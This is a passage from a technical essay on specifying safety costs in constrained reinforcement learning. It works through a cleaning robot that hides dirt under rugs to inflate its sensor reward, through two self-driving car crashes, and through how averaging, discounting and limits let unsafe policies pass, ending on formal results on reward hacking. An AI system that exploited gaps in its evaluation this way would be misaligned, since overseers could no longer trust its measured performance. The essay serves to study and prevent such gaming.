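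To fix this, Osei added a cost of 1 each time the robot covers dirt, and 1 if it is still carrying dirt at the last step of the episode. Training subtracted this cost, weighted by a fixed λ of 2, from the sensor reward. The table shows what each unit of dirt contributes, with an extra column for a cost function that lacks the carrying term.

| What happens to the dirt | Sensor reward | True reward | Osei's cost | Cost without the carrying term |
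|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers it to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The robot is still carrying it at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot never touches it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the sensor reward equals the true reward plus Osei's cost. Adding up all the dirt in an episode gives the identity

sensor total = true total + cost total.

Osei calls the sensor reward the proxy, so the paper's equation is proxy = true + cost. The sensor total here is the rise in the sensor reading since the start of the episode. The cost is therefore exactly the amount by which the sensor reading overstates the robot's work, even though nobody measures the true reward during training.

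The identity also shows what λ does. Leaving aside discounting and some extra hints that Osei used to speed up learning, the robot's training score is the sensor total minus λ times the cost total. Substituting the identity turns this into

true total + (1 − λ) · cost total.

With λ at 0, hiding a unit of dirt scores as much as delivering it. With λ at 1, the training score equals the true reward, and hidden dirt adds nothing. At Osei's value of 2, each hidden unit subtracts 1 from the score. Any λ above 1 makes hiding dirt worse than leaving it alone, so a designer with this cost function does not need to choose λ precisely.

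After training with the cost, the final policy used no rugs and delivered two of the four units. Osei's totals for that run were 3 for the sensor, 2 for the true reward and 1 for the cost, which satisfy the identity. The totals for the robot trained without the cost were 2, 0 and 2, and they satisfy it too. (The paper also gives a final sensor reading of 23 for both robots. The grid starts with 20 clean squares, so a rise of 2 should have given the robot trained without the cost a reading of 22. One of the two figures must be wrong, although the conclusion does not depend on it.)

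### Deleting one term

The identity would give an unusually strong guarantee if a designer enforced the cost strictly. Suppose the software stops the episode, or blocks the offending actions, once the cost total reaches some cap K. Then in every episode, and not only on average,

true total ≥ sensor total − K.

Suppose Osei had thought of the rugs but not the carrying. The cost function would contain only its first term, as in the last column of the table. The robot trained with the cost used no rugs, so the same behaviour would have a cost total of 0 instead of 1. Its sensor total would still be 3 and its true total 2. A designer who set K to 0 would believe the robot must have delivered at least three units, and would be wrong by one.

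The guarantee therefore depends on a complete list of exploits. If uncounted tricks add u to the sensor total, the true total can be as much as u below the formula's guaranteed value, and u cannot be determined from the recorded numbers. Osei describes the final policy as free of both rugs and abandoned dirt, but a cost of 1 with no rugs can only have come from the carrying term, so that term was counting something that a check for rugs would have missed.

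In CleaningGridWorld, this omission can hide at most one unit of dirt per episode, because the robot has to empty itself before it can pick up more. That limit comes from the robot's small capacity, not from the cost function. A robot that could hold all four units could vacuum the whole room, keep the dirt, and show a perfect sensor reading with a cost of zero. If it could also push dirt out of the sensor's view, it would have a third way to hide dirt, which would need a third term. The identity also leaves out every harm other than hidden dirt, so breaking a vase on the way to the bin would not change any of its three totals.

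Osei acknowledges most of the experiment's limits. The robots were trained on only one grid layout, so the results do not show whether the fix works in other rooms. Osei kept λ fixed throughout and did not test the version with a strict cap. Osei also notes that the identity depends on each unit of dirt having exactly one fate, and leaves open when other environments would allow similarly exact accounting.

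The constrained robot also learned from stored demonstrations. Osei generated 20 episodes of honest cleaning before training and drew half of every training batch from them, because random exploration easily finds the rug trick but rarely finds the long sequence of moves a delivery needs. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true performance fell back towards that of the robot trained without the cost, so the penalty alone was apparently not enough. The constrained robot also trained for 800 episodes, while the other trained for 500, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the cost.

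Discounting also weakened the carrying term. The identity uses undiscounted totals, but the robot learned with a discount factor of 0.95, so a penalty of 2 that is 14 steps away counts for slightly less than 1. If the robot picks up dirt that early and never delivers it, it scores slightly better than if it had left the dirt alone. This may be part of why the robot was still carrying a unit at the end under the final policy.

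### Two crashes and the rules behind them

Two well-documented road crashes show similar mistakes outside the laboratory. Both involve rules that engineers built into a car's driving system rather than costs used to train a robot, so they are evidence about how people specify safety, not about constrained learning.

On 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the probable cause as the human operator looking at her phone when she was supposed to be watching the road. It lists Uber's poor assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors, and includes two features of the driving system's design in its account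 of that risk.

One was an omission. The system predicted where each object would go partly from a typical goal for that kind of object, and it had no goal of crossing the road for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movements, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. It detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, then switched repeatedly between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change, the system discarded its record of her earlier positions, so for most of that time it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane.

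A system's specification can omit a hazard that the people running the system know about. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, operators had reported people crossing mid-block, and operator training covered the situation. The NTSB concluded that the company had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

The other feature was the rule for emergencies. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the system waited one second before acting. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres, and it relied on the operator to step in. After that second, the system braked to prevent the crash if it could still do so within its limit. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually, but would not brake hard just to make the crash less severe.

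In Tempe, the system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so the delay took up nearly all the remaining time. The car hit her at about 39 miles per hour. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay could be reasonable in a system still under development, but found that refusing to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads. The rule against hard braking in such cases has the same flaw as a cost that is always 1 for a collision, since it gave no weight to the difference between a fast crash and a slow one. After the crash, Uber made the system consider jaywalking as a possible goal for pedestrians and keep the movement history of objects it reclassified. Uber also phased out the delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an impact.

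The other crash happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then drove forward about 20 feet with her underneath it. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash for Cruise, which filed a redacted copy with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). Exponent thought the car might have been unable to avoid hitting her, but why it moved again matters more here.

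Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), a notice to the US road safety regulator, explains that the company's system chose what to do after a collision based on features such as who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. Moving out of traffic is sensible after many minor collisions, but it is dangerous when a person is under the car.

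Exponent's analysis attributes the car's choice to pull over to a wrong input. Just before impact, the pedestrian was lying on the road, and the relevant laser sensors had only her raised leg in view. The system therefore placed her at the side of the car and recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one. A side impact called for a less severe response, so the car looked for a place to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, which should have satisfied the rule, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. It eventually stopped because the system detected that one wheel was not turning like the others and treated this as a malfunction.

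Exponent did not blame the response rule, and one part of it was well designed. After a collision, the system treated every object that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable person. Because of this deliberate overcounting, the system's trouble recognising the pedestrian made no difference to its response, according to Cruise's filing. The designers had no similar protection for the location of the impact, so one wrong reading could make the system treat the collision as less serious. The recall applied to all 950 units with that collision software, and Cruise stated that with the updated version the car would have stayed where it was.

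### A general penalty on side effects

If people cannot list every harm, they might instead penalise the robot for changing the world more than its task requires. In support of this idea, Amodei and colleagues argued in 2016 that a random change is much more likely to be bad than good, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. They also thought that such a penalty could carry over from one job to another, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot both need to avoid knocking over furniture. The penalty could cover the vase in Goal1 even if nobody had listed vases as something to protect.

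Victoria Krakovna and colleagues developed a well-known version in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). It starts from how easily the robot could get the world into a given state s from its present state s̃. The reachability of s is

R(s̃; s) = the highest value, over all policies, of E[ γ^N ],

where N is the number of steps needed to reach s and γ is slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. A state that the robot can never reach has a reachability of zero. As γ approaches 1, reachability becomes simply the probability of ever getting there. A softer version also gives partial credit for reaching states that are similar to s.

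"Relative" means that the penalty applies when the robot makes states less reachable than they would have been if it had done nothing. If the robot breaks a vase, it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact, so it incurs a penalty even though the cost function doesn't mention vases. There is no penalty if the vase would have fallen over anyway. "Stepwise" means that the comparison with doing nothing starts again at each step.

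This penalty addresses omission, at least for lasting damage. But it replaces a list of harms with a single proxy, which can both miss harms and penalize harmless changes. A robot that frightens someone, or causes pain that soon passes, may leave every later state as reachable as before. Some tasks also require permanent changes. In CleaningGridWorld, dirt in the bin can never return to the floor, so the penalty would apply to legitimate deliveries of dirt as well as to rugs. Ray and colleagues objected on similar grounds to a stricter approach that requires every mistake to be reversible, because it also rules out good actions that are irreversible. Amodei and colleagues made a related point about their own proposal, noting that people want to avoid harm to others and don't need protection from side effects that everyone likes.

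*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) reviews methods that penalise a robot's impact on its environment. It describes early results as promising for some types of side effect, but concludes that important challenges remain in basic design decisions. With relative reachability, the designer has to decide what counts as doing nothing, which is far from obvious for a car on a motorway, and which states are similar enough to count as the same. If the robot's model of the world treats all vases as identical blocks that never break, the robot will count pushing one off a shelf as a change it could undo in a few steps.

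The penalty also does not protect a person whom the robot fails to notice, because it can only compare states that the robot can tell apart. It would therefore work best as an addition to a list of named costs, and a designer could give it its own limit. That limit would be hard to choose, because few people could say whether an average loss of reachability of 0.02 means a scuffed floor or a broken window. A limit such as "in the lava at most 1% of the time" is easier to understand before training starts.

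## How costs are added up and where the limit is set

Suppose a designer has avoided every mistake described so far, and the cost at every step is correct. Training then adds up those costs over an episode, often gives later steps less weight, averages the totals over many episodes, and compares the result with a limit. Any of these operations can let an unsafe policy meet the limit.

### Averages over episodes

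Suppose the limit on average cost per trip is 1. A delivery robot completes 99 trips without incident, then spends 100 steps of the hundredth pushing through a crowd, at a cost of 1 per step. Its average cost is 1, so it complies. A second robot that gets too close to somebody for one step on every trip has the same average. During training, the usual update for λ would also be the same for both robots, because it depends only on the gap between the average cost and the limit.

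*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) states that if costs are never negative, the average cost of the worst share α of episodes is at most the overall average divided by α. A limit of 25 on the overall average therefore allows the worst tenth of episodes to average as much as 250.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how close trained robots come to that bound. They ran policies from five standard algorithms for 100 episodes each in Safety-Gymnasium and compared the average cost with the average of the ten highest-cost episodes. On the task in which the Point robot must reach goals, CPO's average cost was 19, under the limit of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. CPO also barely did the task, with a return of 2.9, compared with about 25 for three algorithms that broke the limit. On a box-pushing task, another algorithm averaged 8,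 but its worst tenth averaged 76. A benchmark table that gave only the averages would list both algorithms as safe.

Stronger guarantees often still apply to the average cost. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove that, under their assumptions, every policy their method tries during training respects the limit with high probability. But the limit applies to each policy's expected cost, so an individual episode can still go far over it.

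An average is a sensible measure for harms that accumulate, such as scuffs on a floor, but a poor one when unsafe steps concentrated in one trip are much worse than the same number spread over a hundred trips.

### Discounting

In CleaningGridWorld, discounting weakened the penalty for keeping dirt, although episodes lasted only 40 steps. In longer episodes, discounting can make a limit almost meaningless. A discounted total multiplies the cost at step t by γ^t. With γ at 0.99, a collision at step 500 adds 0.99^500, or about 0.007, so about 150 such collisions equal one at the start. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a robot could incur no cost for 138 steps, stay in a hazard for the remaining 862, and have a discounted total just under 25.

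Wachi and colleagues include a discount factor in their standard definition of the cost limit, but software often applies discounting to only some of the calculations. In Tetteh and Fleming's experiments, the networks that predicted future cost learned from discounted totals, while the final evaluation used undiscounted ones. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) likewise sets its limit on the undiscounted total and uses discounting only in the network that predicts cost.

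This arrangement is less dangerous because the network discounts from the robot's present step rather than from the start of the episode. A collision ten steps away has a weight of about 0.90, which is enough to teach the robot to brake. But when the robot chooses its route at the start, a collision 500 steps away has a weight of only 0.007. The robot may therefore learn to swerve at the last moment without learning to take a safer route.

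Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how far discounting can weaken a guarantee. They wanted a robot to have at most a probability δ of doing anything unsafe in an episode of n steps. Without discounting, it is enough to keep the expected number of unsafe steps at or below δ. If the designer discounts both the cost and the limit, the guaranteed bound rises from δ to κδ, where

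κ = (1 + γ^−1 + γ^−2 + … + γ^−(n−1)) / n.

Mestres and colleagues' humanoid robot made 50 decisions a second in ten-second episodes, so n was 500. With γ at 0.99, κ would be about 30, and a designer who asked for a 1% chance of failure would be guaranteed only that the chance was at most 30%. With γ at 0.999, the guaranteed maximum would be 1.3%. These are worst cases, in which the unsafe steps all come at the end. The researchers nevertheless used discounting because it worked better in practice, and they point out that a designer can restore the guarantee by tightening the limit by a factor of κ.

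### Crashes that end the episode

Many simulations end an episode when the robot crashes, which stops the total cost from growing. A fatal crash scores 1, while a robot that spends 30 steps at the edge of a hazard without crashing scores 30. With a limit of 25, a robot can therefore crash in every episode and still satisfy the constraint, while the robot that never crashed violates it.

The reward may discourage crashes even if the cost does not. *ReBound* (2026), on fast driving, shows that when collisions end episodes, the learned value counts only the reward up to the first collision. A robot that crashes therefore gets none of the later reward. This is a heavy loss if that reward would have been positive, but if it would have been negative, the robot does better by crashing early.

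That may explain a result in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), in which a robot arm had to reach a goal among pillars. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, one version of the policy collapsed to a collision rate of 100%. The reward subtracted the distance to the goal and a small penalty at every step, so a quick collision would have stopped these deductions. The collision penalty was also part of the reward, not a separate cost. In the main experiments, the arm could pass through the simulated pillars and received a penalty for each step inside one.

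Some researchers deliberately end episodes to enforce constraints. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) ends the episode at any violation, on the grounds that an ideal policy never breaks a constraint and so doesn't need to learn what to do afterwards. *CaT* (2024), on legged robots, argues that this can be too conservative and teaches a robot nothing about recovering. It instead makes the probability of termination grow with the size of the violation.

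A designer can also take crashes out of the shared total. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) uses a separate constraint for falls, which the software checks only at the last step and which requires the probability of a fall to be zero. Milder events then don't affect whether a fall is acceptable. Alternatively, the designer could count every step remaining after a crash as unsafe, so that a crash at step 400 of 1,000 would have a cost of 600. This would at least remove the advantage of crashing early.

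### Costs that can be negative

A cost of 1 or 0 gives no warning before the robot enters a hazard, so a designer might prefer a cost that rises as the robot approaches. An obvious choice is the decrease in distance to the nearest hazard since the previous step:

c_t = dist(t−1) − dist(t).

Over an episode, each intermediate distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel and the undiscounted total is

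dist(0) − dist(T).

Suppose a robot starts 2 metres from a hazard, drives to within 5 centimetres, and then backs away to 2 metres. The approach adds 1.95 to its total cost and the retreat subtracts 1.95, so the total is zero. The total depends only on the starting and final distances, so a robot that drove straight through the hazard and stopped 2 metres beyond it would also have a total of zero. Discounting weakens this cancellation only slightly. If the approach takes 20 steps and the retreat takes the next 20 at the same speed, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the retreat cancels about 82% of the approach.

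In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) tried this cost in Safety Gym. With it, neither CPO nor PPO-Lagrangian reduced the original cost to zero. He and colleagues concluded that a cost needs to be non-negative for a limit of zero to work. Wachi and colleagues also assume a non-negative cost, which they say is important for their proofs.

A negative cost is harmless if it only spreads the limit over the episode. Mestres and colleagues start from a cost of 1 − δ/n for an unsafe step and −δ/n for a safe one, with a limit of zero. Over n steps, the total cost is the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so this is equivalent to counting unsafe steps with a limit of δ. The equivalence fails if episodes can end early, because less than δ is subtracted over a shorter episode.

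### Other forms of constraint

Researchers have several alternatives to a limit on the average. The table applies them to the delivery robot that has one disastrous trip in a hundred. C is the total cost of an episode, P is probability, and ξ is a limit on the cost of a single step.

| Form | Condition | Result for this robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average total cost | E[C] ≤ 1 | Complies, at 1 |
| Chance constraint | P(any unsafe step in the episode) ≤ δ | Complies if δ is 0.01 or more |
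| Conditional value at risk, worst tenth | CVaR_0.1(C) ≤ 1 | Fails, at 10 |
| Per-state constraint | P(c_t ≤ ξ) = 1 at every step t | Fails if ξ is below 1 |
| Almost-sure constraint | P(C ≤ 1) = 1 | Fails |

A chance constraint limits the probability that anything goes wrong, regardless of how severe the failure is or how many unsafe steps occur. It requires a sharp line between safe and unsafe states. Wachi and colleagues show that a limit on the average number of unsafe steps can replace it, because the probability of at least one unsafe step is never higher than the expected number. The replacement is stricter. To guarantee at most a 1% chance of an unsafe trip, the designer would set the average limit to 0.01, and the delivery robot would exceed that limit by a factor of 100 even though its chance of an unsafe trip is exactly 1%.

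Mestres and colleagues found that training directly on the chance constraint tended to stall, possibly because its signal is sparse. They trained on a summed cost instead and reported the share of episodes with at least one violation. Their humanoid learned to squat without lowering its body below the permitted height, and it violated the constraint less often than one trained with PPO-Lagrangian.

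Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst share α of episodes:

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) × the integral of F^−1(u) from u = 1 − α to u = 1.

Here F^−1(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes does not exceed. With 100 test episodes and α at 0.1, CVaR is the average cost of the ten costliest episodes. Papers define α differently, which could easily cause a specification error. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* uses α for the share left out, so its 0.9 is Tetteh and Fleming's 0.1. A designer who copied Tetteh and Fleming's 0.1 into a system that uses the other definition would average the worst 90% of episodes instead of the worst 10%.

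CVaR depends more than a chance constraint on the sizes of the costs, since they determine which episodes count as worst and by how much. It adds little if the underlying quantity can only be yes or no. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies a CVaR limit to quantities measured at each step, such as velocity, where the worst tenth of readings shows how fast the robot went. For navigation, the quantity is either 1 or 0, so if 3% of steps are unsafe, the worst tenth averages 0.3, which is the frequency multiplied by ten.

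A CVaR limit is also harder to train against. *Learning Fast, Tool aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (2025), which describes a system for robots that work beside people, considered CVaR but chose an expected-cost limit because it was simpler to implement and tune. Tetteh and Fleming tested four families of stronger constraints, including CVaR limits, on navigation among many hazards. As the methods penalised cost more heavily, return fell towards zero, yet the worst tenth of episodes still averaged a cost above about 130.

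Tetteh and Fleming had more success with simulated running robots that had to respect a speed limit. One CVaR-based method kept the worst tenth of episodes within the limit in every training run on three of four tasks. Ordinary Lagrangian methods with tighter limits also did so in single runs. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail can be controlled when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and productive. In one of the navigation tasks, only 7% of episodes were safe. But every success was in running and every failure in navigation, so they could not tell whether this or some other difference between the two kinds of task explained the results.

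A per-state constraint prevents the robot from offsetting a dangerous moment with a long safe stretch. But it detects only harm that is visible in a single state, so it misses strain or heat that builds up over many acceptable steps. A weaker version limits only the average cost at each step. A robot with an independent 1% chance of collision at every step would meet a limit of 0.01 throughout, but would almost certainly collide at least once in 1,000 steps.

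An almost-sure constraint applies to the total in every episode, apart from events of probability zero. One way to enforce it is to let the policy observe its remaining budget η, which starts at the limit and changes according to

η_(t+1) = (η_t − c_t) / γ.

The episode satisfies the constraint as long as the budget never falls below zero. This method requires non-negative costs, since a negative cost would refill the budget, and a policy that can stay within budget in every episode. It also has the same problem with discounting. With γ at 0.99, an unspent budget of 1 grows to about 152 by step 500. A robot could then incur a cost of 1 at each of the remaining 500 steps, in every episode, with a discounted total of only about 0.65.

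### Consecutive unsafe steps

None of these forms depends on whether the unsafe steps within an episode are consecutive. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) illustrates this with two paths along the edge of a forbidden area. Their total costs are similar, but one path stays inside for up to eight steps in a row and the other for at most three. Eckel and colleagues consider the long stay more harmful and less useful for learning where the boundary is.

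Their metric, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), finds the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, m_τ, and divides it by the episode's length, l_τ. It takes the highest value in each batch of training episodes D and averages over batches:

EMCC = E[ max over τ in D of (m_τ / l_τ) ].

In the hardest level of their test environment, two algorithms had the same rate of unsafe steps over training, 0.11. In the last third of training, however, one had an EMCC of 0.20 and the other 0.50. (These figures average only the highest tenth of batches.)

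Dividing by length also helps when episodes end early. Early in training on a hopping-robot task, one algorithm had a lower cost per episode than another, partly because its episodes were much shorter. But its EMCC was higher (0.85 against 0.76), which suggests the low cost was misleading.

EMCC does not solve the problem of the crash that scores 1, because it measures duration. If the robot crashes at step 500 after no other unsafe step, its longest unsafe run is 1 step and its EMCC is 1/500, or 0.002. Thirty consecutive steps at the edge of a hazard in a full episode of 1,000 steps give an EMCC of 0.03, which is fifteen times higher. A robot can also lower its EMCC by crossing a forbidden area quickly. In three of the four levels, a Lagrangian algorithm learned to drive straight through, finished with a cost of about 9 against a limit of 5, and had the lowest EMCC of any algorithm in the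 last third of training. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC alongside the cost curve, and leave training against it to future work.

### Choosing the number

Somebody has to choose the limit, whatever form the constraint takes. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, lets users adjust the limit partly to make tasks harder or easier. That is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but a limit set this way doesn't measure how many collisions anybody would tolerate.

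The same cost limit also permits different behaviour depending on how the cost is defined. *CRAX* assigns a fixed cost for exceeding a speed limit, but for some hazards the cost grows as the robot goes further in. Cost also depends on depth in He and colleagues' version of Safety Gym. With a limit of 25, a robot 10 centimetres inside a hazard could stay for 250 steps if the cost per step is its depth in metres, but for only 25 steps if the cost is 1 per step.

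*Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023), on legged robots, avoids some of this confusion by using eleven separate constraints. Six limit how often something undesirable happens, and five limit the average of a physical quantity, such as the speed at which a foot slides, so a designer can set limits in familiar units. For certain robots, some limits were so loose that the untrained policy already met them, so those constraints may do little.

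If costs cannot be negative and the limit is exactly zero, a policy meets the limit only if practically every episode has zero cost. Any unsafe step then breaks the limit, so it makes no difference how the designer averages or discounts costs, or that a crash scores only 1. He et al. similarly say that meeting a zero limit in expectation is equivalent to safety in every state. But some useful tasks may have no policy with zero cost.

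The software may also not fully enforce a limit of zero. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the limit on collisions to zero but caps λ so that the experiments can explore different trade-offs between safety and performance. Once λ reaches its cap, the robots can accept a collision whenever it brings enough reward, as they would with a fixed penalty.

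### AutoCost

He et al. studied why training does not bring the cost to zero even when the limit is zero. In Safety Gym, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both reduced the average cost to 0.5 when that was the limit. With a limit of zero, neither eliminated violations, even after training had settled.

The first experiments used negative limits, which no policy can satisfy. With a limit of −0.1, CPO came close to zero violations, and with −1.0 it reached zero, but it earned much less reward. Because CPO always exceeded the negative limit, every update only reduced cost. For PPO-Lagrangian, a negative limit made little difference. One possible reason, based on the update rule for λ, is that λ already can't fall when the limit is zero.

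The next version of the cost, which penalized every decrease in distance to a hazard but gave no credit for retreating, produced the opposite pattern. PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations with satisfactory reward, while CPO reached zero quickly but performed the task badly. With a cost of 1 whenever the robot failed to move away from the nearest hazard, both algorithms reached zero or nearly zero violations but lost most of their usefulness. That formula also penalizes standing still, so a robot can score zero only by retreating at every step.

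Since no hand-designed cost suited both algorithms, He and colleagues searched for one automatically. Each candidate was a tiny neural network with 41 parameters that took readings from the hazard sensors and produced a non-negative cost to be added to the original. They began with 50 random candidates. For each, they trained one robot with CPO and another with PPO-Lagrangian, then measured how much of the original cost the robots still incurred. They kept the best tenth, randomly altered their parameters to produce the next generation, and repeated the process. Once enough candidates had brought that cost to zero, they chose among them by reward. Designers can now also ask a language model to write a cost.

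The winning cost eliminated violations for both algorithms on the task used for the search. It also worked when He and colleagues changed the task, replaced the hazards with pillars, or used the Car robot. With the Doggo robot, it worked only with PPO-Lagrangian, because CPO never learned the task. The robots generally earned less reward than without the added cost. A map of the cost showed that it penalized positions just outside the hazard. A hand-made safety margin three times the normal size also eliminated violations, but with considerably less reward.

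Training still did not bring the combined cost, original plus added, down to its limit of zero, although it did bring the original cost down to zero. The robots violated the written constraint, which was overcautious, while satisfying the one that people cared about. This is like training against a tighter limit than necessary, except that the search added the extra caution where it was most useful.

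The search needed a trusted original cost to score its candidates, so it could not correct an omission in that cost. When He and colleagues trained with only the added cost, there were fewer violations than with only the original cost, but still some.

### Costs that training underestimates

The network that predicts future cost can cause violations regardless of how the designer adds up costs or sets the limit. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) traces many such violations to this network. Every prediction contains some error, and a robot trying to reduce cost prefers the actions with the lowest predicted cost, which are often those whose cost the network has underestimated.

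Suppose two actions each have a true future cost of 10, and the network independently predicts 8 or 12 for each with equal probability. The lower of the two predictions is 8 in three cases out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. Choosing the lower prediction therefore underestimates the cost on average, even though each prediction is unbiased. The error also spreads to earlier states, because the network learns their costs partly from its predictions for later ones.

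Gao and colleagues compared the networks' cost predictions with the real average over 1,000 episodes. Under both CPO and a PID Lagrangian method, the networks consistently underestimated the cost in several environments. These violations are optimisation errors, since the cost function and the limit were what the experimenters intended, and the networks were wrong about how much cost the robot would incur.

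The proposed remedy, MICE, stores recent states in which the robot incurred a cost. When the robot enters a similar state during training, MICE adds an extra cost and adjusts that amount according to how far off the predictions have been. In tests with a limit of 25, this brought the prediction error close to zero and reduced violations, usually without much loss of reward. Adding a constant to the predicted cost worked less well, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

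MICE stores a state only if the environment returned a positive cost there, and Gao and colleagues assumed in their experiments that these costs were free of noise. For real robots with unreliable readings, they suggest storing states whose expected total cost is high, which would smooth out individual errors.

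## How optimisation finds the gap in a wrong constraint

Training can exploit a wrong cost function just as it exploits the prediction errors that Gao and colleagues studied. A robot trained for reward tends to settle on behaviours whose written cost is too low, because they let it get more reward while still satisfying the constraint. So an error that affects one behaviour in a hundred can determine what the robot does nearly every time, and a more thorough search makes this more likely.

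### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind this, two of which matter most for cost functions. In the "regressional" form, the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so the candidate that scores best on the measure is usually not the best candidate. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone gets very tall players, few of whom are the best available. In the "extremal" form, optimisation leads to cases so unusual that the correlation no longer holds. A penalty on a robot's speed near people can fail this way.

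The damage depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount, that is, on the tail of its error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that this tail determines whether optimising a measure too hard is merely useless for the goal or actively harmful, and that long tails make harm more likely. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a benign case in which the goal has a heavier tail than the error, so the top-scoring candidates are good.

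Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem for learning agents. Two reward functions are hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ exists for which

J_1(π) < J_1(π′) and J_2(π) > J_2(π′).

If J_1 measures what people want and J_2 is the reward they wrote, a change that raises J_2 looks like progress in training but can lower J_1. Suppose an owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A reward that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, while the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks one set of clean rooms above another when the owner prefers the reverse.

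That second case is fragile. Once policies can also choose at random, Skalse and colleagues prove, two reward functions avoid every such reversal only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The result still holds if only policies close to the best are considered. For a finite list of policies, other safe pairs do exist. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof of this last claim needs one more condition, which excludes a degenerate case.)

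Skalse and colleagues say their own definition is arguably too strict. It counts a reversal even if no training run would ever come across it, so a reward it classes as hackable may never be hacked. They suggest several alternatives to optimising a reward, including constrained reinforcement learning. But Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) write in *Correlated Proxies* that constrained reinforcement learning "simply shifts the difficulty" to specifying constraints and weights.

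### From rankings to limits

A cost function also assigns a number to each state and action, so the theorem applies to a written cost and an intended cost. But a constraint only separates policies above the limit from those below it, and doesn't use the rest of the ranking. An overcautious cost can therefore rank many policies wrongly and still exclude every unsafe one.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose people are sleeping in three rooms, and a robot may enter at most one per night. The written cost counts entries to only the first two. As with the attic and the kitchen, the written and intended costs never rank two lists of rooms in opposite orders. Yet a robot that enters the first and third rooms has a written cost of 1 and an intended cost of 2, so it passes a limit of 1 and breaks the rule. For a constraint, the absence of reward hacking in the 2022 sense is therefore neither necessary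 nor sufficient for safety.

Training for reward can lead to a false acceptance in two ways. First, it moves the policy to the edge of the written feasible set. Suppose the best accepted policy stayed strictly below its limit while some forbidden policy earned more. The robot could then raise its return by following the forbidden policy in a small share of episodes, while keeping its average cost within the limit, so the first policy was not the best. Therefore, whenever the limit reduces the reward the robot can earn, the best policy reaches the limit, and a designer cannot count on slack to absorb a small error. If the written cost misses a tenth of the harm that the final policy does, a limit of 25 permits about 27.8 units of harm.

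Second, some false acceptances lie well inside the written set. The loading bay in the three-route example can be one under a looser limit, and so can carried dirt in Osei's CleaningGridWorld if the cost counts only rugs. Such behaviours have little or no written cost, so the robot can use them freely, and only a very tight limit would exclude them.

An uncounted harm can also grow without the robot finding any clever shortcut. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a result from the economics of employment contracts, where workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. They prove that an optimised agent with finite resources puts too little effort into whatever its evaluation leaves out. A robot that must divide its sensing time between the path ahead and the space behind it will neglect the space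 behind if its cost function counts only frontal collisions.

### Safety hacking

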